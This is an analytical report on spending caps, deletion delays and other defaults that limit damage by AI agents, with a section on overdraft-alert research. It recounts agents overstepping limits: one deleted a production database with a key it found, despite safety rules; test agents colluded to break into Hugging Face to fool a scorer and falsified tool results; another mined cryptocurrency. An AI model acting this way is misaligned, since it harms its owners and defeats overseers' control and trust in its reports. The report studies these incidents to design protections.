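Stripe's *projects billing* shows that a single typed command changes a limit. Agents use the same tool, and Stripe's instructions for the command don't mention separate approval by a person. Stripe recommends running the command when a limit blocks a purchase, so an agent trying to get past the error could find that advice and follow it.

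Stripe is stricter with platforms. It tells them to get fresh approval from an authorised user before raising a limit, and not to let a coding agent call the purchasing system directly. The command-line tool could easily follow the same rule.

### Eight providers can charge $800

Stripe enforces every limit separately for each provider, and what it calls a global limit is only the default for each one. Lahtinen describes a single cap "across everything in your project", but this contradicts Stripe's documentation, which is more recent and comes from the company that enforces the limits.

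The most an agent can spend is therefore the number of providers multiplied by the limit. With eight providers at $100 each, an agent could spend $800 a month without exceeding any provider's limit. Eight is plausible for one ambitious project. A Stripe template for a subscription business lists eight, although some are alternatives to each other. Stripe lists more than 60 providers in total, and an agent that used 60 could spend $6,000 a month, nearly as much as the DN42 scan cost.

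Stripe advises users to cap their total spending by setting provider limits that add up to their budget. A $200 budget split evenly among eight providers allows $25 each, which is too little for Prisma's Pro plan, so the user would have to choose which providers get more. The total also rises if the agent adds a ninth provider, because the new one starts with the global limit. A very low global limit, with higher limits for the chosen providers, would mostly prevent this.

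Stripe could offer a shared budget more easily than any single provider. It processes the charges and already shows users their spending across all providers, so it could check each new charge against an overall limit. But one service could use up the shared budget. If an agent spent the whole $200 on an AI model, nothing would be left to renew the database, and the user's website might go down. Banna gives a similar reason for separate limits. Combining a shared budget with separate limits would work better, because the agent could then spend at most $100 of the shared $200 with the model provider.

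A card issuer could also limit total spending across providers. If the user registered a virtual card with a $200 monthly limit, the issuer should decline any charge that would exceed it, including charges that bypass Stripe's token. But the issuer would decline that charge even if it was for the most important service.

An overall limit at Stripe would also not cover purchases that an agent makes through other platforms. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to take the same role as Stripe. If an agent used two platforms with the same default, eight providers could each charge $100 a month through each platform, for a total of up to $1,600. A limit on the card behind both platforms would cover all of these charges.

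### Other controls on agents' payments

Stripe Projects gives an agent a standing allowance, whereas some other systems require user approval for each purchase. With *link-cli*, a tool for Stripe's Link digital wallet, an agent submits a spend request and receives card details only after the user approves it. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits each payment token to a single purchase, with a maximum amount and an expiry date.

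Requiring a person to approve each purchase makes a runaway bill much less likely, but people can become careless when they receive repeated requests, as Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code suggested. Individual approval also works better for an item with a fixed price, such as a pair of shoes, than for a metered service, whose final price isn't known in advance.

A virtual card works at almost any seller that accepts cards, even one with no specific support for agent payments. The owner can give each agent a separate card with its own limit. If the owner doesn't set a limit, the protection depends on the issuer's default.

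Visa and Mastercard have developed tokens that carry information about what the customer wants to buy. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* quotes the investment bank KeyBanc as saying that agents can use these tokens with any seller that accepts agent payments through the two networks. If a customer has asked for running shoes under $120, a network could in principle use that information to decline a payment for a $900 television.

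Existing payment systems were designed for purchases made by people, so they can't verify an agent's authority to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, which are instructions that the user signs cryptographically. A user can sign a mandate for a particular basket of goods, or sign one that sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, and let the agent buy later. The seller can check that nobody has altered the instructions. The first version of AP2 supports payments that a seller collects from the buyer, such as card payments.

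| Control | What the user approves | What limits spending |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe Projects | A payment method | A monthly limit at each provider, on by default |
| *link-cli* | Each spend request | The approved request |
| OpenAI's payment token | Each purchase | A maximum amount for one purchase |
| Virtual card | Giving the agent the card | The card's limit across all sellers |
| AP2 mandate | A basket, or conditions for a later purchase | The signed instructions |

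How well a mandate protects the person who signs it depends on its wording. If someone signs "buy whatever the project needs, up to $5,000", an agent that misjudges what the project needs could spend the full $5,000.

### How a provider can recognise an agent

A provider can apply a special limit to agents only if it knows which customers or requests involve one. The most dependable way to identify agents is to issue each one its own credential. Firerun's *Vercel Connect Now Mints a Separate Stripe Key for Each Agent* (2026) describes how a developer using the hosting company Vercel can give an agent that writes daily revenue reports a Stripe key that can only read charges.

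Signed requests work without a special account. The agent's developer publishes a public key, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the provider checks the signature to learn whose software sent the request. Some agents instead identify themselves with a label attached to the request, but any program can omit the label or copy another program's.

Providers can also guess from behaviour whether a bot is making a payment. Stripe may give sellers a score for the likelihood that a bot is using a payment token, and recommend blocking the payment or letting it continue. These scores help against fraud, but a legitimate agent is also a bot, so a high score does not show whether the user wanted the purchase.

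A limit on agent credentials does not apply to an agent that uses its owner's ordinary key, because its requests look to the provider like those from the owner's other programs. According to Vercel, most apps and agents that connect to Stripe use the default key, which has full access to the account. The DN42 operator also gave the agent a personal AWS key, so such a limit would not have applied.

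### Limits for agents or for everyone

Strict limits on agent credentials can lead owners to bypass them. If an agent keeps hitting a $50 limit, its owner may find it easier to hand over an unrestricted key than to request an increase. Providers can make this less likely by letting owners approve an increase within seconds.

Providers can also attach the limit to a product that agents use. Sanity's *New: Agent Actions Spending Limits* (2025) announced a default monthly budget of $100 for Agent Actions, a set of AI features in Sanity's content-management software. The budget applied to every organisation, and Sanity suspends the features when spending reaches it. Sanity can enforce this limit without working out whether the customer is a person or an agent.

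Dust, which companies use to build AI agents, goes further and limits everyone's use of its API. Standard workspaces can spend $1,000 a day by default, after which Dust blocks calls until midnight UTC. It also blocks calls temporarily if its spending tracker fails. The limit protects a customer whose agent uses an ordinary API key, but an agent that reached it every day for 30 days would still spend $30,000.

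A spending limit on every account has to be high enough for ordinary businesses, so it allows larger accidents. A limit on agent credentials can be much lower because the rest of the business keeps running when an agent reaches it. Using both makes sense because an agent using someone else's keys would still face the account-wide limit.

### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

A low limit can still allow the wrong purchase. InfoQ quotes a commenter who noticed that the agent in the launch demonstration bought superseal.cc when the user had asked for superseal.club. Domains usually cost far less than $100, and Hughes warns that purchases like these "do not unwind".

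The *Developer Terms for Stripe Projects* (Stripe, 2026) make users responsible for everything their agents buy, including purchases that exceed the agent's authority or result from bugs and hallucinations. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe. Users must take disputes to the provider and confirm that they are acting as a business, developer or professional, not as a consumer.

Those terms don't remove a cardholder's legal rights against the card issuer, but these rights mainly cover fraud. In the United States, Regulation Z generally limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder receives no benefit. A user who gave an agent a card and asked it to buy a domain probably gave it authority, even if it bought the wrong domain.

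The rules for debit cards are similar. Regulation E, which covers consumers' bank accounts, generally doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or access code to the person who made it. The exception is when the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Both regulations were written with people in mind, so it is unclear how a court would treat payments made by software that ignored its instructions.

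Cardholders can also ask their bank to reverse a charge, which is called a chargeback, for example because goods never arrived or did not match their description. In the demonstration, the domain arrived as described, so a claim on those grounds would be weak. If a claim succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss. OpenAI's specification leaves refunds and chargebacks to the seller and its payment processor.

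Consumers in the EU and the UK have a stronger option, because they can cancel many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover personalised goods or some digital content, and business customers don't have it. The confirmation in Stripe's terms could therefore matter to a hobbyist who wants to cancel.

Signed mandates would make some disputes easier to judge. If the user had signed an instruction to buy superseal.club, the record would show that the agent did not follow it. The record would not settle who should pay, since the seller filled an order that looked valid and the agent's developer was not a party to the sale. AP2's designers say that unclear liability threatens the adoption of agent payments.

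Providers could avoid many of these disputes by giving agents' purchases a short cancellation period by default. If Cloudflare emailed the user and waited an hour before registering a domain, the user could correct superseal.cc to superseal.club at no cost to anyone. The delay would annoy users who need a domain immediately, so they should be able to skip it. A delay would also do little to prevent unwanted spending on computing power or AI model calls, which an agent can use up within the hour.

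## Agent harm that a budget does not catch

A spending cap works well against damage that grows with spending, such as a retry loop, which costs about half as much if it runs for half as long. Other damage comes from a single action that costs almost nothing. If a provider charged a tenth of a cent for each request to delete a database, a $100 cap would allow 100,000 deletions.

### The PocketOS database

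PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The company's founder described the deletion in a widely shared post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, or storage disk, at the hosting company Railway. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway one request. Nine seconds later, the production data was gone. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains and didn't know the key could delete anything.

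The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Crane's post predates the recovery, so it overstates the permanent loss.

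None of the spending defaults would have helped. Neither account mentions a charge for the request, and any charge would have been far below a sensible cap. A quota on requests would also have been too loose, because the agent needed only one request and Railway's *Public API* lists hourly limits of 10,000 on the Pro plan and 100 on the free plan. According to *Delete a volume*, from the cloud company Akamai, deleting a volume there stops the billing for it. An agent that deleted everything would therefore lower the bill, and cost anomaly detection could even register the change as an improvement.

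### What Railway changed

Before the incident, customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API were immediate. The delay therefore protected people using the website but did not cover most deletions by agents. On 1 May, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for volumes deleted through the API. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

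Railway already knew that its API deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that API deletions were permanent and had no grace period. Railway changed this only after Crane's post spread. DigitalOcean similarly restored Raisup's account after a public complaint.

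The fix may also be incomplete. Railway's instructions for its command-line tool still describe deleting a whole project as permanent, and users can skip the confirmation by adding a short option to the command. In June, a customer accidentally deleted a live project this way and asked for it back (whoszsubham (2026), in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*). Support replied that deletions from the command line or API were immediate and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. That contradicts Abdelwahab, who wrote that all deletions now had the delay. Perhaps the new rule covers volumes but not whole projects, or the reply was out of date.

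Crane and Railway also disagree about whether keys could be restricted. Crane says every Railway key had full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but that Railway's process for creating a key did not make the choice obvious, and he promises to look at it again. Railway's documentation partly supports both accounts. Customers can limit a key to one environment, so a staging key should not have been able to affect production. But they can't limit these keys to particular actions, so a key for managing production domains could still delete the production database. Only OAuth, a system through which a user grants an outside application specific permissions, allows limits on actions.

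A customer who wanted a read-only key for an agent learned on Railway's forum that none existed. The answer, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, suggests telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. But PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, and the agent ignored them.

### Defaults for destructive actions

Delayed deletion avoids the main weakness of an anomaly hold. The delay applies to every deletion, so the provider doesn't have to guess which ones are mistakes, and there are no false alarms. The cost is extra storage. If a volume costs $15 a month, keeping it for another 48 hours costs about $1.

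A 48-hour delay is still rather short. A database deleted at 4 p.m. on a Friday would be permanently lost at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone at a company that closes for the weekend had noticed. Roboflow, which sells tools for building image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects for 30 days, even when a program deletes them through the API. Roboflow's *Manage Trash* explains that customers can delete a project permanently only through the website. Akamai, by contrast, warns that deleting a volume cannot be undone.

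Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This is stronger than Roboflow's rule, because some agents can operate a website. It would also let customers who need to delete something immediately, such as personal data they uploaded by mistake, skip the delay by confirming on a phone.

These defaults work only when the provider can recognise the destructive action. An agent with the database password could erase every record but leave the volume in place, which would look like ordinary use to the provider. The customer would then need a backup that the agent could not reach. A delay also can't take back data that an agent has copied.

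### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

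The test required agents to break into software and retrieve a hidden code, but some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They already had a way to work out the codes, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

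The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR relied heavily on AI models to read the agents' records and warns that these models were often unreliable, so its figures are estimates.

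Neither company has published what the agents' computing cost. The agents ran on OpenAI's own systems, so an outside provider's cap would not have limited most of that cost. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days, eight times the accounting agent's bill.

A lower budget for each agent might have helped a little. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to agents that used an exceptional amount of reasoning, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply after many agents' runs ended on 12 July. But budgets can also create a risk, because an agent near its limit may have less to lose. METR found that some agents recruited others with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks.

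Limits on new accounts would not have mattered either. The agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI has seen no evidence that they succeeded. They used credentials that existing users had left exposed online.

The most relevant default is therefore to cancel leaked credentials automatically. After an earlier breach, Hugging Face said it was expanding its ability to find and invalidate leaked keys, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. The agents still found 14 working keys that let them change data. An expiry date on every new key would add protection that doesn't depend on anyone finding the leak.

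An anomaly hold, which automatically pauses the affected servers, might have limited the damage. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, which began on a Saturday, but the agents kept their access until Monday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response. An automatic pause would have been faster, although a false alarm would interrupt everyone whose work depended on those servers.

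### Cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba

An agent can also misuse computing power that its owner has already paid for. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba researchers trained an agent model called ROME with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

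The researchers at first suspected an outside attacker or a badly configured network. When the alerts kept recurring at irregular times, the team compared them with its records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused it. None of the agent's tasks included or required mining. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to a computer outside Alibaba's network.

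The alert showed that something on those servers was breaking the rules, but not that the agent was the cause. Without the training records, the team might have kept looking for a hacker. Even the matched records don't show why the agent began mining. The researchers call it a side effect of training, which is plausible, but they don't test that explanation against others. They also don't report how much the agent mined or what the mining cost.

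A spending cap would probably miss an agent that mines cryptocurrency on GPUs a company already rents. Suppose the company rents 100 GPUs for training at $2 an hour each. It pays $200 an hour however they are used. If an agent diverts five of them to mining, the company loses $10 worth of training an hour, but its bill stays the same until the delay forces it to rent the GPUs for longer. A new-account limit would not help because the agent already has access to the GPUs.

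Processor load is a poor warning sign of mining on training servers, because those servers are supposed to be busy. Network traffic was more revealing. A hold triggered by the firewall could have stopped the mining, and a default that blocks connections to unapproved addresses might have prevented it. Such a block needs to be paired with monitoring, because OpenAI's agents got around similar restrictions.

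| Incident | Billed usage | Hard cap | Anomaly hold | New-account limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Close to zero | No help | No help if based on cost | No help |
| Hugging Face break-in | Not published | Little help | Might have shortened the attack | No help |
| Alibaba mining | Not published; GPUs already in use | Unlikely to help | Could have helped if based on network traffic | No help |

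### Infrastructure outside the agent

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose much broader protections. They argue that training an agent to behave well is not enough, because other people need to know who is responsible for it and what they can do if it causes harm. They want shared systems outside the agent to attribute its actions to someone, shape how it interacts with others, and detect and remedy harm.

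Attribution could build on existing login systems by adding an identifier that links an agent to its user. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, and in the meantime they had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the agents immediately, OpenAI might have stopped them sooner.

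An agent using someone else's credentials would appear to be that person. Records also need to be inaccessible to the agent. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained at least one falsified tool result. Most were small tests by agents trying to fool the scorer.

Chan and colleagues suggest shaping what agents do by giving them separate channels and letting a person or a monitoring system intervene. Railway already offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived credentials and lets the owner choose which projects the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent bypassed these controls by finding an old key and using the ordinary API. A separate channel is of limited value if agents can still get around it this way.

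The remedies include incident reports and rollbacks, which reverse what an agent has done. Railway's 48-hour delay is a simple rollback.

### Power over who may run agents

If providers accept only agents with approved identities, whoever approves the identities decides who may run an agent. A small developer might need permission from several cloud, payment and AI companies, some of which sell competing agents. Chan and colleagues compare their proposal with HTTPS, the system that secures connections to websites. Almost anyone can set up a secure website, but a few browser makers decide which certificate issuers to trust.

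While investigating the break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own servers. A smaller company might not have had the hardware or expertise to do so. Meanwhile, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running under reduced safeguards because OpenAI was testing them.

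Hugging Face does not oppose safety measures on commercial models, and it sent its feedback to the providers. Still, its experience is a good reason to prefer defaults that don't require a provider to judge who the customer is. Delayed deletion and expiring keys protect a hobbyist and a large company in the same way, without making either ask permission to run an agent. Identity checks and holds do require that judgement, so customers need a quick way to appeal. Providers could also accept identifiers from any issuer that meets a public standard, so that losing one company's approval would not shut a developer out everywhere.

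## Automatic overdraft alerts and the evidence on default effects

A protective default is useful only if customers keep it and it changes what they pay. Researchers measured both in experiments at two large UK banks, which automatically signed customers up for text alerts about overdrafts. More than 90% of customers kept the alerts, and the most effective alerts cut the most expensive charges by almost a fifth. AI agents also tend to accept preselected options, at least when the default doesn't interfere with their task.

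### Why customers paid charges they could have avoided

With an arranged overdraft, the bank and the customer agree in advance on how far the account can go below zero. An unarranged overdraft begins when the bank allows a payment that takes the account past the agreed limit, or below zero if the customer has no arranged overdraft. If the bank refuses the payment, it may charge a fee for an unpaid item.

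Grubb, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report the experiments in *Sending Out an SMS*, a *Journal of Finance* article. Their summary for the finance industry, also titled *Sending out an SMS* (Grubb, Nieboer and colleagues, 2025), explains how costly overdrafts were. The effective interest on unarranged borrowing sometimes exceeded 10% a day. UK customers paid an estimated £2.6 billion in overdraft and unpaid-item fees in 2017, and 5% of them paid more than half of it. Customers could have avoided over half of their days in overdraft by using savings or a credit card, but many hadn't noticed that they were overdrawn.

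Regulators first tried to reduce overdraft charges by giving customers more information. Banks sent customers yearly summaries of their fees, which had no effect on charges. From 2012, banks also had to offer text alerts, but an earlier FCA study, also titled *Sending out an SMS*, found that only 3–8% of customers had signed up by early 2015. The Competition and Markets Authority, another UK regulator, then ordered banks to enrol customers automatically in some alerts by February 2018.

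### How the experiments worked

The two banks randomly assigned 1.1 million customers to either a control group or a group that received a new kind of alert. The researchers then compared the charges each group incurred from November 2017 to April 2018.

They tested alerts with two kinds of timing. The bank sent a just-in-time alert when the customer entered an overdraft or a payment was about to fail. It sent an early warning while the customer still had money, usually when the balance fell below £50 or £100. Adams, Grubb and colleagues (2018), in *Time to act*, gave the first results:

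| Customers | Alert | Change in total overdraft charges |
|---|---|---|
| With an arranged overdraft | Unarranged borrowing or a failing payment | Down 3.7% |
| Without an arranged overdraft | Unarranged borrowing or a failing payment | Down 18% |
| With an arranged overdraft | Arranged borrowing has begun | Down 7.3% at one bank, 2.7% at the other |
| With an arranged overdraft | Balance below £100 | No clear effect at one bank, down 2% at the other |
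| Without an arranged overdraft | Balance below £100 | Down 4.6% at one bank, no clear effect at the other |
| With no overdraft at all | Balance below £100 | No clear effect |

The figure in the first row looks small because these customers mostly paid for arranged borrowing, which that alert did not mention. Their unarranged charges fell by 13%.

In the final paper, just-in-time alerts reduced unarranged overdraft and unpaid-item charges by 17–19%, and arranged overdraft charges by 4–8%. Grubb and colleagues estimate that these reductions would save UK customers £170 million to £240 million a year. The 2018 estimates were slightly lower, and the FCA's earlier study found reductions of 21–25%. That study compared customers banks enrolled at different times, without random assignment, so the experiments are more reliable.

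Customers without an arranged overdraft saved an average of only 46p each a month, partly because most of them rarely paid any charges. The experiments can't show whether banks raised other prices to recover the lost revenue, which is also a concern with usage alerts on mobile phones.

### Why the alerts worked

Most of the savings came from customers moving money they already had. Grubb and colleagues found that about a quarter of just-in-time alerts led to transfers, which averaged £465. Spending fell by only about £4 per alert.

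The banks charged no fee if customers restored a positive balance by the end of the day, so an alert at 9 a.m. was just as useful to someone who read it at lunchtime as to someone who read it immediately. Cloud customers usually have no such grace period. The overdraft results are good evidence that people respond to timely alerts, but they probably overstate how much an alert alone would save a customer whose agent is spending quickly.

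Early warnings gave customers more time, but adding them to just-in-time alerts produced no statistically significant extra saving. One likely reason is false alarms. Adams and colleagues checked past records from two banks to see how often a customer whose balance fell below £100 then became overdrawn. This happened only 12–14% of the time for customers without an arranged overdraft and about half the time for those with one, so the rest of the warnings would have been unnecessary. Raising the threshold would have given customers more notice, but also caused more false alarms.

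The early warnings may still have had a small benefit, and Grubb and colleagues say their results do not rule out savings large enough to matter. But the pattern is a reason not to expect much from the notices that AWS and Google send at 50% of a spending cap, since a customer who reaches half the cap midway through the month is on track to stay within it.

Alerts could also have made customers careless about checking their balances, because they expected the bank to warn them. Adams and colleagues tested this by looking at how soon each customer's balance first fell below the alert threshold. No alert had gone out by then, so any difference had to come from knowing about the alerts. At one bank, customers with arranged overdrafts were about 2% more likely to cross the threshold at any given time if they had low-balance alerts. Customers without arranged overdrafts were about 3% less likely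 to, and most other groups showed no difference. These results show little sign that alerts made people careless, though a hard cap might have a stronger effect because it offers more protection.

### Who gained most

With alerts, customers who rarely paid overdraft charges tended to avoid the largest share of them. The FCA's earlier study found that these customers avoided up to half of their charges, while heavy users still paid most of theirs. But heavy users often saved more in pounds, according to *Two Studies of Overdraft Alerts* (Caflisch, Grubb and colleagues, 2018).

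A likely explanation is that a larger share of heavy users' borrowing is deliberate, because they need the money. People can learn from an alert that they are overdrawn, but it doesn't give them the money to repay the overdraft. Suppose one customer pays £1 a month in charges, all of it for accidental overdrafts, and another pays £20, of which £4 is for accidental overdrafts. If alerts prevent half of the accidental charges, the first customer saves 50p, or 50%, and the second saves £2, or 10%. These invented figures reproduce both findings.

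The experiments mostly fit this pattern. Among customers without an arranged overdraft, just-in-time alerts cut charges by 28% for those who had paid none in the previous six months and by 9% for heavy users, but did not reduce them for the group in between. At the same bank, alerts about arranged borrowing did not reduce charges for heavy users, who kept paying more than £27 a month.

Cloud customers differ in a similar way. A hobbyist's $6,000 bill is almost certainly an accident, while most of a large company's $6 million bill is intentional. A default that prevents accidents could eliminate nearly all of the hobbyist's bill but only a small part of the company's.

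### How few people changed the settings

Nearly everyone kept the automatic overdraft alerts, but more customers opted out when it was easier. Adams and colleagues report that 7–10% opted out at a bank that let them do so by replying "NO" to a text message, compared with fewer than 2% at a bank where they had to change their alert settings. A low opt-out rate can therefore reflect inconvenience as well as satisfaction.

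In a telephone survey, 84–92% of customers who remained enrolled found the alerts helpful, and 3–8% disliked them. Still, 20–28% would have preferred to decide for themselves whether to sign up.

Asking customers to sign up was much less effective than enrolling them automatically. When one bank emailed customers to explain how to set up low-balance alerts, 9.1% did so, compared with 0.4% without a prompt. AWS's mention of spending limits during an upgrade is also only a prompt.

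Customers also kept the threshold the bank had chosen, even though many would have chosen another. Banks set the automatic low-balance alert at £100 for customers with no overdraft. Among similar customers who signed up on their own, 40% chose £10, the most popular threshold, and only 14% chose £100. Yet only 0.1% of the bank's automatically enrolled customers changed the threshold. If cloud customers behave the same way, a provider that sets a default cap is in practice choosing the amount for almost everyone who keeps a cap. A $100 cap and a $1,000 cap might draw equally few complaints but have very different results.

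The overdraft results support making some protections compulsory for providers. The FCA extended automatic alerts to arranged overdrafts and to more banks in 2019. Grubb and colleagues argue that the rules are still needed, noting that in May 2025 Santander stopped sending five kinds of text alert that regulators did not require. This is fair evidence that a voluntary protection can disappear, but not strong evidence of harm, because one of the five was the low-balance alert, which had saved customers little in the experiments.

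### Why defaults influence people

Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* describes three reasons why people stay with a default:

- **Ease:** keeping the default takes less effort than changing it. The difference between the two banks' opt-out rates is a clear example.
- **Endorsement:** people take the default as a recommendation. If AWS preselected a spending limit of $150, a new customer might reasonably assume that AWS considers $150 sensible for an account like theirs.
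- **Endowment:** the default becomes the reference point, so people think of changing it as giving something up. Someone who already has a cap may see removing it as a loss of protection, while someone without one may see adding it as a restriction.

Endorsement matters most when customers know little about the choice, as they often do with cloud billing. Providers therefore have a responsibility to choose defaults well, because customers may trust a number that the provider picked without much thought.

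A provider could require customers to choose whether to have a cap. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when that was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose. If cloud customers want caps as much as these participants wanted to donate, a compulsory question at signup would protect nearly as many of them as a default would, and nobody would have a cap without knowing it. However, as with Willison's checkbox, a person would have to answer the question.

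### How large the effect usually is

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies covering 73,675 participants. The average effect of defaults was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

The letter d stands for the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.68 means that the default moved people's choices by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. For a choice between two options, a standard formula converts d into something easier to picture. If half of people would choose an option anyway, then making it the default changes the odds of choosing it to:

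Odds = e^(1.81 × d)

With d = 0.68, the odds are about 3.4 to 1, so 77% of people would choose the option, up from 50%. Columbia Business School, where some of the researchers worked, gives the same 27-point difference in its summary.

The effect of defaults varied widely. Most of the studies found that defaults worked, several found no significant effect, and two found that the default made people less likely to choose that option. Defaults were more effective for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and when they worked through endorsement or endowment.

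There are good reasons to expect smaller effects in practice. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so averages of published studies tend to be too high. The dispute over this publication bias centres on a 2022 review by Mertens and colleagues, which covered many kinds of nudge (changes in how choices are presented that leave every option available). According to Data Colada, the review averaged 447 effects and found d = 0.43.

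Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), combining several statistical models that estimate how many weak results went unpublished. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that their corrected average was d = 0.04 and that another team's correction was also about zero.

The corrected figure for defaults is probably higher. The Behavioral Scientist reports that "structure" nudges, which include defaults, kept an effect of 0.12, while almost every other category fell to 0.02 or less. The table applies the same formula to each estimate.

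| Estimate | d | Share choosing the option, if 50% would choose it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults, 58 studies | 0.68 | 77% |
| All nudges, before correction | 0.43 | 69% |
| "Structure" nudges, after correction | 0.12 | 55% |
| All nudges, after correction | 0.04 | 52% |

Data Colada objects to averaging such different interventions at all. A reminder to use fewer towels and automatic enrolment in a pension are both nudges, but the average of their effects is a poor guide to either. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier's team welcomes the discussion of how much the studies differ. The team had already written in its original article, quoted by PsyPost, that "some nudges might be effective" even if the average effect is close to zero.

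This objection is persuasive for defaults, because some of their effects are far too large for publication bias to explain. *The Limits of Defaults* cites an early pension study in which 86% of new employees joined the plan when enrolment was automatic and 50% joined when they had to sign up. It also notes that later research found smaller and less consistent effects. In the overdraft experiments, automatic enrolment raised participation from under 10% to over 90%, an effect size of about d = 2.4. Those experiments are also less vulnerable to publication bias, because the FCA published results for the alerts that failed as well as those that worked.

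A default can have a large effect on enrolment but only a modest effect on the outcome people care about. The overdraft default changed participation by more than 80 percentage points and charges by less than 20%. Pensions have a similar gap, because employees who are enrolled automatically may later stop contributing or withdraw the money. The number of accounts with a cap is therefore a poor measure of success for cloud providers. A better measure is the reduction in customers' losses from accidents, minus the harm from interruptions.

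### Would developers and companies keep a default cap?

Developers and companies have more reason to change a default than bank customers did. Bank customers could ignore an overdraft alert without losing anything, but the online shop in the earlier example lost about $45,000 in profit when it reached its spending cap. If the shop's owner thinks there is a 1% chance of that each year, the expected annual loss is $450, which easily justifies spending five minutes changing the cap in the billing settings. But a hobbyist who spends $15 a month has almost nothing to gain from removing a $150 cap.

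If customers reasoned this way, the businesses that most needed continuous service would opt out and small accounts would stay protected, which is roughly what Willison wants from the checkbox. The risk is that many companies have nobody who makes the decision. Heaton says most businesses have only an alert, and Vercel says most apps and agents use Stripe's default key. These remarks suggest that software teams, too, leave defaults alone, even unsafe ones. However, neither remark comes from a controlled comparison, and Vercel sells an alternative to that key.

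People who opt out may also need protection more than those who stay. At the bank with the easy opt-out, Adams and colleagues found that customers with arranged overdrafts who later opted out had been paying an average of £8.83 a month in arranged charges, compared with £5.40 for those who stayed. The customers who opted out also logged in to mobile banking more often, so they may have felt they were already watching their accounts. Similarly, a developer who uses agents heavily might be confident enough to remove a cap and more likely than most to have a runaway agent.

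A provider could allow for this by making the cap easy to raise and slightly harder to remove. A company that expects to spend $2,000 a month could choose a $10,000 cap in one click and still be protected against a $50,000 accident. Default caps on mobile data are a closer comparison than overdraft alerts for how customers react to an interruption, because those caps stop the service.

### Do AI agents accept defaults?

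If an agent opens the account, it decides whether to keep the default. Experiments show that agents accept defaults at least as readily as people do, even though effort should matter less to software than to a person and an agent has no obvious reason to feel attached to a setting.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave eight language models a game that people had already played. The player chooses among baskets containing different prizes, and can spend points to see what is inside before choosing. Half of the games began with an offer of a default basket. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time when it was offered and 51% of the time when it was not. Three of the models, GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, accepted the offer essentially every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate.

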